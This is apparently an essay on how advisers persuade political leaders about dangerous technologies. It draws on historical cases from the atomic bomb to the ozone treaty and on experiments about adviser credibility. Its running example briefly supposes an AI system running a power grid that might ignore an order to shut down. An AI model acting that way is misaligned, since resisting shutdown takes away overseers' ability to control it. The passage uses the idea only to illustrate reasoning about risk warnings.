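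Kertzer also analysed 43 years of American surveys on foreign policy. Elites and the public often disagreed about policy, but much of the gap came from differences in the groups' make-up, such as education and gender, rather than from the elites' expertise. A professor and a minister with similar backgrounds may hold views closer to each other's than to the average voter's.

Pooling matters here because a single comparison can easily miss a real difference. Suppose an experiment splits 100 officials and 1,000 members of the public evenly, within each group, between two versions of an argument. The argument's effect on officials would have to differ from its effect on the public by about 0.4 standard deviations before chance became an unlikely explanation. That is nearly as large as the whole effect of power in the bigger experiment by See and colleagues.

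Politicians can be less rational than other citizens. Sheffer and colleagues, in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with other citizens. The politicians were more inclined to continue a policy they had already spent money on, and more likely to favour whichever option the researchers described as the existing policy. Their willingness to take risks also changed considerably with the wording of the choice. Experience in office evidently doesn't prevent these errors, though the tasks were hypothetical and the politicians had no staff to check their reasoning.

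The attachment to existing policy gives the adviser a practical reason to care how officials describe the grid decision. If the briefing papers present human operators as the current arrangement, supporters of the AI system have to persuade the prime minister to switch. If a pilot scheme has been running for two years, officials may describe the AI system as the current arrangement, and the adviser has to argue for a change.

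Given Kertzer's conclusion, it is reasonable to use experiments on the public to make a first guess about leaders, but that guess can be wrong in ways that matter for warnings. For example, having to justify an answer seemed to affect Danish councillors and the Danish public in opposite ways.

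## What persuaded leaders about earlier dangerous technologies?

In six well-known cases, historians can use the letters, diaries and minutes left by leaders and their officials to trace what advisers told a leader about a dangerous technology, what the leader did next and what else might explain the decision.

### Sachs, Einstein's letter and Napoleon

In the summer of 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, fearing that Germany would build an atomic bomb, drafted a warning to President Franklin Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. Einstein was world-famous and already knew the Roosevelts, according to the FDR Library's *Found in the Archives* (2011), so his signature gave the letter far more authority than Szilard's would have. The letter said that a chain reaction in uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible, that a single bomb carried by boat could destroy a whole port,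 and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized (Bush, 2015, *October 11*).

Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, agreed to deliver the letter in person. Roosevelt was preoccupied with Europe and took more than two months to see him, according to the US Department of Energy's history (OSTI's *Einstein Letter*). When they met on 11 October, Sachs read him a summary that put electricity and medicine ahead of bombs. He ended with a physicist's hope that people would not use atomic energy only to blow up their neighbours. In the Nuclear Museum's account, Roosevelt replied that Sachs wanted "to see the Nazis don't blow us up", then called in an aide and said, "This requires action!"

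In a popular version of the meeting, Sachs also told a story in which the American inventor Robert Fulton offers Napoleon a fleet of steamships that could invade England in any weather. Napoleon laughs at the idea of ships without sails, and England survives. The story would have been a clear appeal to status, since it invites Roosevelt not to be the kind of ruler who dismisses an important invention.

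But the story comes from Sachs's own later accounts, which differ. In one, Sachs opened the meeting with it. In another, the physics bored Roosevelt, and Sachs came back the next morning and won him over at breakfast. The history is shaky too, because the French government helped pay for Fulton's submarine experiments before it lost interest. Roosevelt's reply to Einstein does not mention Napoleon.

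In that reply, dated 19 October, Roosevelt (1939, *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*) thanked Einstein for "data of such import" and announced a board to investigate uranium, with members from the Bureau of Standards, the Army and the Navy. The warning had led to action within eight days, but the board's first research grant was only $6,000. In March 1940 Einstein signed another letter, pointing out that Szilard's paper on how to start a chain reaction would soon be published unless someone held it back. *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding* describes the pressure for money as blackmail, which fits neither kind of framing.

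The full bomb programme began only after a British committee concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible. The Nuclear Museum nevertheless considers Einstein's letter vital. It may have been, since it started American research, but the British findings might have done the same two years later. Germany also invaded Poland between the signing of the letter and its delivery, so Sachs probably had less persuading to do about Hitler in October than he would have had in August.

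Roosevelt's remark about the Nazis concerned the country's safety, and Sachs could have made the same case to another president, so the argument was mostly analytic by the resignation test. It was also easy to accept, because Sachs asked for a little money and offered the possibility of a powerful weapon.

### Why did Niels Bohr fail?

By 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr was advising the Allied bomb project and worrying about what would happen after the war. No country could keep the physics secret for long, so the Soviet Union would eventually build a bomb too. Bohr thought that Britain and the United States should tell the Soviets about the project while there was still a chance of agreeing on international control.

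Winston Churchill met Bohr in London in May and angrily rejected the idea, as the CERN Courier relates. Churchill spent much of the meeting arguing with his own scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr was a famously indistinct speaker. Bohr asked whether he could write to him afterwards, and Churchill replied that a letter would be an honour as long as it was not about politics. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), dated 22 May, Bohr described how well British and American scientists were working together and, despite this condition, warned that the bomb would change relations between countries.

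Roosevelt was much friendlier when he met Bohr in August. He listened with sympathy and promised to raise the matter with Churchill the next month (johnw, *The Thinkability of Nuclear Weapons*). The date of Bohr's letter shows that Bohr had already met Churchill in London, although the CERN Courier reverses the order. Roosevelt's encouragement therefore came only weeks before he and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's estate in New York.

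Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a short agreement there in September. It rejected the suggestion that the world should know about the bomb, and said that "enquiries should be made regarding the activities of Professor Bohr" to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians (Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). Anyone judging only by how politely each leader had treated Bohr when they met would have counted Roosevelt as a supporter.

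Churchill may have rejected Bohr's technical argument because of British interests. In the same agreement, Roosevelt promised that the United States would keep working with Britain on atomic energy after the war. Britain was the weaker partner, and the privileged access Churchill valued would have been worth less if the Soviets had also been let into the secret.

Churchill's distrust of Bohr could explain the refusal equally well. Soon after the Hyde Park meeting, Churchill complained to Cherwell that Bohr had discussed the bomb with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge who was not supposed to know about it, and had been writing to a Russian professor. If Churchill already thought of Bohr as a security risk in May, no argument from Bohr would have persuaded him.

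Roosevelt's reasons are even less clear. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reports that its editors found hardly any official papers on the Hyde Park talks. Roosevelt didn't show the agreement to any of his advisers (OSTI's *International Control*), and in 1945 the American secretary of war had to ask the British for a copy. The historian Barton Bernstein (*Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*) argues that Roosevelt had long preferred to keep the bomb from the Soviets. If so, Bohr never came close to persuading him, and Churchill didn't need to change his mind.

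### Szilard's second warning

In the spring of 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, Szilard began to question whether the United States needed the bomb. Einstein signed another letter to get him an appointment with Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died before the meeting. Harry Truman's White House sent Szilard to James Byrnes instead. Byrnes was about to become secretary of state and was Truman's representative on the Interim Committee, which advised on how to use the bomb.

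They met on 28 May at Byrnes's home in South Carolina. Szilard warned that using the bomb would start an arms race with the Soviet Union. According to *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), Byrnes replied that the government had spent two billion dollars on the bomb and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Byrnes also thought that a show of American strength would make the Soviets easier to deal with in Eastern Europe. He appealed to Szilard's own interests too, suggesting that Szilard, as a Hungarian, should not want Russian troops to stay in Hungary.

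Four days later, Byrnes recommended to the Interim Committee that the United States use the bomb on Japan. Independent evidence suggests he saw the bomb as a diplomatic tool, since the Nuclear Museum's biography also says he hoped it would make Russia "more manageable". But nobody took minutes of his conversation with Szilard. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's manner and wish to take part in policy had made a bad impression, so Szilard's credibility may have mattered here as well. Byrnes had probably also made up his mind before Szilard arrived.

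Szilard's concerns about the atomic bomb got a hearing and some money in 1939 but a rebuff in 1945. Too much had changed for the comparison to show why. In 1939 he was offering a president a new source of power for a few thousand dollars, while in 1945 he was asking the government to hold back a weapon that had cost two billion. The listener, the messenger and the state of the war were also different. It is also unknown whether Byrnes would have responded better to an argument about his own standing, such as the blame he might face once the Soviets had a bomb, because Szilard doesn't seem to have tried one.

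### A weapon for weaker countries

In the late 1960s the United States had a large biological weapons programme. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, opposed it and had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against such weapons. When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, he asked Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to look into the matter. Kissinger then ran into Meselson, a former colleague, at an airport (Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2012).

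Meselson based his argument on American interests rather than on the cruelty of the weapons. The United States could already destroy any enemy with nuclear weapons, so germs added little to its power. Biological weapons were also cheap, and every improvement American scientists made would show poorer countries how to kill on a scale that only the richest could otherwise afford. The strongest country therefore had the most to lose from making them respectable. In an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Meselson described the logic of the memorandum Kissinger's staff prepared for Nixon, and recalled that the president had "little hesitation" once he saw the question.

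This argument concerned the country's power rather than Nixon's own, so it too was mostly analytic by the resignation test.

The US government opened a formal review on 28 May 1969 and issued its decision on 25 November (Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*). The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed forces, wanted to keep an offensive option, but nearly everyone else agreed that the country did not need one. Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same, and later turned the Army's weapons laboratory at Fort Detrick over to cancer research.

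The official case study, Tucker and Mahan's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009), attributes the decision to a combination of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's summary (2013). Vietnam was probably one of them. In 1969 the United States faced heavy criticism for spraying Agent Orange and other herbicides there, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Renouncing biological weapons, which the military was not using, let Nixon offer his critics a concession while the spraying continued.

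The same article suggests that the administration's public reasons differed from its private ones. Secret field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill huge numbers of people. If defence planners feared that poorer countries would use them as a "poor man's atomic bomb", they had reason to tell the world that the weapons had little military value. In that case, Nixon accepted Meselson's conclusion because the weapons were too effective, contrary to what his public position implied.

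A smaller decision a few months later is better evidence of Meselson's influence. The November announcement did not mention toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. In January 1970 Meselson circulated a paper called *What Policy for Toxins?*, and in February Nixon renounced toxins as well. Members of Congress had also complained about the omission, so Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* goes too far when it credits the decision to Meselson alone, a claim it makes while introducing an interview with him. Still, the question was narrow and the decision came within weeks of his paper, which leaves less room for other causes than the broad renunciation did.

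### What did two films do to Ronald Reagan?

On 4 June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Four days later, at a meeting about missiles with senior officials and sixteen members of Congress, Reagan recounted the plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think" (Kaplan, *Dark Territory*). After fifteen months of studies and memos, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

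Sixteen years earlier, in April 1967, the engineer Willis Ware had given the same warning in a paper explaining that someone who broke into one part of a shared computer network could move freely through the rest. The chief scientist of the Pentagon's new network found the paper annoying and begged his superior not to burden the team with security. Ware later advised the *WarGames* screenwriters and told them that some officers left a line into the real computer open so that they could work from home. So when Reagan responded to the film, he was in a way responding to Ware's paper.

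The film drew Reagan's attention to computer security. He asked a factual question about the film, and Vessey could answer quickly because a Pentagon official already knew the subject well. In Druckman's model, the film raised the weight the president gave to computer security, and Vessey's answer changed the score. Without people like Ware and that official, Reagan's interest might have gone no further than telling the story at a meeting.

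Kaplan describes the directive as the first by a president on computer security, but a once top-secret directive from 1976 had already given the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the job of helping to protect private ones (Federation of American Scientists' *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications*, 2012). The later directive achieved little. It put the NSA in charge of all computer systems in the country, which alarmed civil libertarians in Congress, and senior politicians then largely forgot the subject for about a dozen years.

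The other film was *The Day After*, a television drama in which nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. Reagan saw it on 10 October 1983, before its broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983) for that day he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". People often say the film turned him from a Cold Warrior into a peacemaker.

Reagan's diary only partly supports that story. The film clearly upset him, but he concluded that day that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. By 18 November, two days before the broadcast, he was calling it "anti-nuke" propaganda in another *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983). The administration planned to "take it over" and present the film as a reason to continue existing policy.

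The same entry suggests two explanations other than the film for any change of heart. Reagan had just been briefed on the complete plan for nuclear war, which he called "a most sobering experience". He also wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody should reassure them. Soviet leaders had in fact feared an American first strike that autumn, during a NATO exercise. Reagan saw the film, received the briefing and learned of the Soviet fears within about six weeks, so we can't tell from the timing of later decisions which of them mattered.

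Officials had already briefed Reagan on the war plans in February 1982. The outline for that briefing included an estimate that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans. A few days later he watched the opening of an exercise in which much of a map of the United States "turned into a sea of red". The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, based on declassified papers, concludes that nobody knows what he thought of the briefing or the exercise. It is also not known whether anyone told him the result of Proud Prophet, a 1983 war game in which the first exchanges killed half a billion people.

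Reagan's earlier views also weaken the claim that the films converted him. He had talked of abolishing nuclear weapons since the 1960s (Heritage Foundation's *"1983" and "The Brink" Review*), so the films can't have created that wish, though they may have made it more urgent. Declassified minutes from December 1984 give "the total elimination of nuclear weapons" as his goal (War on the Rocks). Reagan did sign a treaty to remove medium-range missiles in 1987, but by then the Soviet leader was Mikhail Gorbachev, who was willing to negotiate.

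Nobody seems to have told Reagan that he had less control over nuclear decisions than his briefers claimed. This might have been a powerful argument, because he hated the idea of having to make those decisions in a crisis. According to the National Security Archive, the 1982 briefing outline listed an option to leave certain cities out of an attack. In practice the president had no such option, because the planners had defined a "city" so narrowly that an attack meant to spare cities would have destroyed them anyway.

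### Two policies from one theory

In December 1983 five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published an article in *Science* arguing that smoke from a nuclear war could block out the sun and freeze the interiors of continents for months. The idea became known as nuclear winter.

Officials might have dismissed the theory as politics because Sagan was a prominent critic of the arms race, but scientists at Lawrence Livermore, a government nuclear weapons laboratory, had reached a similar result in August. They estimated that a war with about 6,300 warheads could cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 percent or more and cool continental land by up to 30°C, although they stressed how uncertain this was. The laboratory's founder, Edward Teller, tried to refute the theory but conceded that the possibility "has not been excluded" (Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts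 of Nuclear War*, 2024).

In a February 1985 clip included by Retro Report, Reagan himself cited "a great many reputable scientists" who believed that nobody would win a nuclear war. The next month his defence secretary sent Congress *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), which accepted that the basic mechanism was plausible but disputed the numbers. It cited a new study of wildfires around 3,500 hypothetical targets, which found between 30 and almost 300 times less smoke than comparable results from Sagan's group. It also pointed out that the group's model left out the oceans, which would have slowed the cooling.

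These were fair criticisms, but Weinberger's conclusion didn't depend on them. He wrote that in earlier debates about the global effects of nuclear war, officials had decided that the basic policy would be sound even if the effects were very severe. The United States had to prevent war by keeping a strong deterrent, and missile defence might one day remove the threat. But Timothy Wirth, a member of Congress, concluded from the same theory that the country should "build less". The Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* reported that military planners still weren't considering smoke and dust when they chose targets.

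This may have been motivated reasoning, but it could also have been consistent logic. A leader who already believes that nuclear war would be a catastrophe and that deterrence prevents it can treat evidence of an even worse catastrophe as a reason to strengthen deterrence. To change policy, scientists would have had to persuade Weinberger that deterrence might fail, and climate research did not address that question. The technical argument had some influence on beliefs and on the president's public position, but very little on action.

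### A hundred to one

The ozone layer is the case people most often cite to show that evidence can persuade leaders. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. The most likely cause seemed to be chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. By 1987 the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted a treaty to freeze CFC production, then cut it by 20 percent and later by another 30 percent. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and several other officials opposed the second cut and began to question the science.

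Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers was sceptical of regulation until its own analysis changed its position. In a memo of 15 May 1987 (Moore, 1987, *Ozone Background Paper*), the council estimated that the treaty's freeze and first cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States and that the benefits would be about 100 times the costs, even without counting non-fatal cancers or eye disease. The analysis dismayed opponents and swayed some officials who had not taken sides, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), which relies partly on the chief American negotiator's history of the talks.

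The famous ratio covers only the freeze and the first cut, though, while Hodel's group was fighting hardest against the second. The council credited that second cut, an extra 30 percent, with saving another 78,700 lives, or about 7 percent of the total, and wrote more cautiously that it "also appears to be economically justified". The ratio may still have helped by making the treaty as a whole look like a bargain.

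Officials on both sides also made arguments about status. In February a sceptical White House aide, Paul Gigot, warned that the administration might find itself allied with Germany's Green Party. Secretary of State George Shultz argued that backing down would bring an "embarrassing loss of international credibility". Talking points for a meeting with Reagan on 18 June covered skin cancer deaths, the duty to future generations and the cost-benefit case, and ended with the promise of "a major diplomatic and domestic success" (National Security Archive, 1987).

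Reagan wrote in his diary that day, "Right now I don't have the answers." On 24 June he initialled every option that the State Department and the environmental agency supported, including the second cut. The National Security Archive calls what happened in those six days "something of a mystery". The American negotiator credited Shultz's personal interventions. The Iran-Contra scandal had also weakened the conservatives around Reagan. Surgeons had removed skin cancers from Reagan in 1985 and 1987, and Shultz later suggested to film-makers that this helped Reagan see what the ozone hole meant (TIME), in which case his own experience may have persuaded him more than any adviser's argument.

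Business interests had changed too. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a court was likely to force further American cuts if the treaty failed. American producers would then have faced rules that their foreign competitors did not, so they had a reason to prefer a treaty. Militello (2019, *The Battle of Montreal*) argues that the protocol was a way to impose a level of protection that Americans already had on the rest of the world. Reagan's environmental chief told TIME that the president became especially supportive once it was clear that business supported the treaty and that alternatives had a market.

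Scholars disagree about how much the economics mattered. Sunstein (2011, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*) argues that the American government accepted the ozone treaty and later rejected the Kyoto climate treaty because of how each treaty's costs compared with its benefits. Daniel Magraw replies in the same publication that the two problems differ too much for this comparison and that governments may act for other reasons. DeCanio (2003, *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*) takes the middle position that economic arguments played a significant role, but officials recognised that they couldn't do the economic calculations without ethical judgements about risk and future generations.

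British prime minister Margaret Thatcher's training as a chemist can't by itself explain why her government changed its position on ozone protection, though people often credit it for her support. She already had a chemistry degree and experience as a research chemist in 1987, when Britain, home of the large CFC producer ICI, was among the European countries resisting deep cuts. She became a leading advocate only in 1988 and 1989, by which time the evidence against CFCs was much stronger and producers were investing in substitutes. Her training may have helped her follow the new evidence.

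In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which largely followed the American proposals. They acted on forecasts of harm decades ahead, so leaders do not always need to see a disaster before they act. In this case, though, they did need a remedy that industry could accept.

### Comparing the six cases

| Leader | Messenger and argument | What the leader did | Rival explanations |
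|---|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt, 1939 | Sachs, with Einstein's letter: Germany may build a bomb | Set up a small research board | War had begun; British findings drove the full programme |
| Churchill, 1944 | Bohr: share the secret or face an arms race | Refused and agreed to enquiries into Bohr | Distrust of Bohr; Britain's stake in secrecy |
| Byrnes, 1945 | Szilard: using the bomb will start an arms race | Recommended using it | Mind already made up; dislike of Szilard |
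| Nixon, 1969 | Meselson and Kissinger's staff: germ weapons help weaker countries | Renounced them | Criticism over Vietnam; little military demand |
| Reagan, 1983–85 | Films, war briefings and climate scientists: nuclear war could start by accident and would ruin everyone | Ordered work on computer security; kept the deterrent | Long-held dislike of nuclear weapons; Soviet war scare |
| Reagan, 1987 | Economic advisers and Shultz: a treaty saves lives cheaply and helps American standing | Backed cuts of 50 percent | Industry's interests; threat of court action; his own skin cancer |

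Leaders who did what an adviser wanted usually gave up little. Roosevelt spent a few thousand dollars, and Nixon gave up weapons that he didn't think he needed. Bohr and Szilard asked for far more, and both failed. Similarly, the Brazilian mayors in the experiment acted on evidence about tax letters, and sending those letters served their interests anyway.

But once a leader has made a decision, it is easy to find an interest that explains it, whichever way it went. If Churchill had taken Bohr's advice, historians could have said that Britain, a small and crowded island, had more to fear from Soviet bombs than the United States did. Such explanations therefore don't help an adviser much in predicting the next decision.

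The successful arguments also tended to come from insiders. Roosevelt knew Sachs, Kissinger knew Meselson, and Reagan heard from his own general, economists and secretary of state. Bohr and Szilard came from outside politics, and the men they spoke to barely knew them. They also made the most demanding requests, so these cases can't show whether they failed because they were outsiders or because they asked for too much.

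Most of the recorded arguments are analytic, but officials may have left remarks about a president's legacy out of the files. The Napoleon story, for example, if true, is known only because Sachs told it.

The choice of cases is also a problem, because people remember the dramatic ones. For example, if 10 of 100 technical warnings succeeded, and 4 of 20 warnings about the leader's own standing did, a historian who collected only the successes would find more technical warnings and might conclude that technical arguments work better, even though they succeeded at half the rate. Avoiding this mistake would require a list of all the warnings leaders received, including the ones they ignored, and nobody has compiled one for any of these technologies.

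## When does technical argument damage the credibility of the person making it?

A prime minister who can't check the shutdown trials personally has to judge the adviser instead. How likely was this person to warn me if the danger is real, and how likely if it isn't? The first chance divided by the second tells the prime minister how much weight to give the warning:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

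Suppose the prime minister thinks there is a 5 percent chance, or odds of 5 to 95, that the grid system would ignore an order to shut down. A careful adviser would give a warning 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. A warning from this adviser is therefore nine times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing one changes the odds to 45 to 95 and raises the prime minister's estimate to about 32 percent.

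Now suppose the adviser's firm sells manual off switches, and the prime minister thinks such a person would raise the alarm 90 percent of the time if the system were unsafe and 80 percent of the time if it were safe. The warning then raises the prime minister's belief that the system is unsafe to only about 6 percent, even if this adviser used the same words and cited the same trials as the first.

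An adviser's warning carries little information if the adviser would probably have given it even if the system were safe. A prime minister can therefore discount the warning without deciding that it is wrong. Warnings from an incompetent adviser are similarly uninformative, because someone who can't tell a dangerous system from a safe one will warn about both equally often.

People who speak to politicians about science are often told to avoid jargon, hide their doubts, not sound cold about human lives and stay out of politics. Researchers have tested all of this advice, but on the public rather than people in power, and they have mostly measured trust or belief.

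### Jargon

*Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 650 Americans read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. About half saw ten technical terms in each paragraph, and the rest saw plain words instead. Readers rated the jargon versions 4.57 out of 7 for ease of reading, compared with 5.27 for the plain versions. Some readers could see a definition by moving the mouse over a term, but this did not make the reading feel any easier.

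People who found the text harder also resisted it more, for example by agreeing that the messages "were not very credible". They saw the technologies as riskier and supported them less. The effect of jargon through difficulty and resistance was small, at about 0.11 points on a seven-point scale for risk and 0.08 for support. Bullock and colleagues call these effects large, but they base this on how much of the variation in people's answers is explained by their whole statistical model, which includes more than jargon.

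In the experiment, jargon made the technologies seem slightly more dangerous, so an adviser who hopes to alarm the prime minister might gain from using it. The paragraphs had no named speaker, so the experiment can't show how jargon affects a person's reputation. A prime minister might take jargon as a sign of expertise, or suspect that the adviser is using long words to hide a weak case.

### Admitting doubt

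Scientists often worry that people will trust them less if they admit how uncertain a figure is. Whether this happens depends on how they say it. For van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 4,249 people took part in four online experiments. In one, some participants read only that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. These are the pooled effects from all four experiments, in standard deviations:

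| How the text expressed uncertainty | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range barely affected trust in the source, while the vague sentence reduced it slightly. The researchers then included a range in a real article on the BBC News website. Among 1,531 readers who answered questions about the article, the range had no detectable effect on trust in the unemployment figure or in the statisticians who produced it.

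Those figures describe the present or the past, but a warning is a forecast. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted the scores of sports matches. Participants then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser, and could use it instead of their own to try to win a bonus. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more often when it included a range of likely outcomes, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people find it hard to believe an adviser who claims to know exactly what will happen. A range also shows people when their own guess is unreasonable.

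People do mark down advisers who sound unsure. In the same pair's earlier *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, 4,806 participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave ranges or probabilities. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception, that people disliked it when a seemingly confident adviser added the word "probably". So the adviser should tell the prime minister that the chance of a serious blackout is 2 percent and almost certainly between 1 and 4 percent, rather than "it's probably about 2 percent, but I'm not sure".

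Studies differ on the effects of communicating uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. But *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 48 publications with nearly 39,000 participants and found that ranges and probabilities had either good effects or none.

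Most of the harm in that review came from another kind of uncertainty, disagreement among experts, which had no good effect in any of the experiments. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* reports three experiments with 6,489 participants and finds that people also react strongly when they hear that the evidence itself is of low quality. This is a problem for people who warn about AI, because they can easily put a range around an estimate, but they can't hide that other experts disagree with them or that nobody has observed the disaster they fear.

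### Counting lives

An adviser who calculates how many people will die can seem cold. Psychologists have studied this with a moral dilemma in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) told Americans how another person had answered the dilemma. Each participant then decided how much of a small sum to hand to that person. The researchers would multiply this amount, and the other person could return some of it or keep it all.

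The 219 participants given imaginary money handed over an average of 63 percent of it to someone who had refused to push the stranger, and 40 percent to someone who would have pushed. With real money and 144 new participants, the averages were 59 and 40 percent.

This distrust seems mistaken. People who refuse such sacrifices are no more trustworthy with money than people who accept them, according to *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*. In terms of the formula, listeners misjudge the probabilities.

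FORRT lists one successful replication of the original finding, but a later experiment suggests that people who calculate are not always distrusted. In Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, 930 participants read about gas leaking into a hospital ward. A doctor could save the patients by venting the gas into a room where it would harm one soldier. Most participants were in favour of this, and participants on both sides put more trust in people who agreed with them. So people who calculate may do badly in the footbridge experiments mainly because most participants think that pushing the stranger is wrong. However, Everett and colleagues had looked for this favouritism and not found it. Participants in their research who would have pushed the stranger trusted people who would push and people who wouldn't about equally.

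The experiment closest to politics is *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021), in which nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries judged leaders' answers to pandemic dilemmas. They put less trust in leaders who were willing to harm some people to help a larger number, but more trust in leaders who cared about everyone equally. Both positions come from adding up everyone's welfare, so people can't be objecting to the adding up itself.

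Most technical warnings don't ask anyone to accept a sacrifice. If the adviser says that a January blackout would kill about 40 people, the number is a reason to protect them. Reagan's economists seem to have gained support for the ozone treaty by counting the deaths it would prevent. The adviser's credibility is at more risk if they recommend that the grid cut off one small town whenever the AI system misbehaves, on the grounds that this would hurt fewer people. Admitting that the choice is hard might help. In another of the footbridge experiments, with 292 people, participants thought better of someone who would push the stranger if that person had found the decision very difficult, though they did not hand that person detectably more money.

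### Taking sides

Scientists who call for a particular policy risk damaging their credibility less than many of them fear. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a research finding to a call for a specific policy. Participants found him about equally credible in five of the six versions, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Since both policies were specific, the problem was probably the nuclear policy itself, though the experiment can't show whether people disliked nuclear power or just didn't expect a climate scientist to promote it.

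Endorsing a candidate is riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) surveyed more than 4,000 Americans and told some of them, chosen at random, about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted the journal much less and were less likely to ask for its articles on vaccines when Zhang offered them. The endorsement also lowered their trust in scientists in general, while Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

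The formula helps explain the difference. A Trump supporter who hears that a journal backs Biden may conclude that it would criticise Trump's policies whether or not they were dangerous. A scientist who asks for limits on power plants is making a request that most people would expect from anyone who believes the research, so they learn little from it about the scientist's bias.

It is unclear how far this applies to leaders, who are used to hearing from people with political loyalties. A prime minister may even prefer advisers from their own party. But an AI researcher who campaigns for the opposition probably makes all their later warnings to the government less useful, and perhaps their colleagues' warnings too.

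### Should anyone put a number on catastrophe?

The adviser's 2 percent comes partly from 200 trials, whereas researchers who estimate the probability that AI will wipe out humanity have no trials. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should ignore these estimates.

Kapoor and Narayanan go through the ways people can estimate a risk. An insurer can count past car accidents, but no past extinctions resemble one caused by AI. Astronomers can work out an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but there is no comparable theory of how AI develops. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement. They can earn trust by being right about common events, but that record is weak evidence of their skill with very rare ones. Someone who says 1 percent when the truth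 is 0.01 percent could go a whole lifetime without anyone being able to prove the mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, which a number without a method behind it does not provide.

Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance of it happening by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median forecaster with an excellent record on ordinary events put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and hardly moved closer together.

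Defenders of probability estimates reply that refusing to give one only hides the judgement. Suppose that keeping AI off the grid for five years would cost the country 5 billion, and that the worst disaster this could prevent would cost 500 billion. The ban is worth the cost if the chance of the disaster is above 1 percent. A prime minister who grants the licence but won't discuss probabilities still acts as if the chance were lower. If the prime minister states a figure, other people can at least argue with it.

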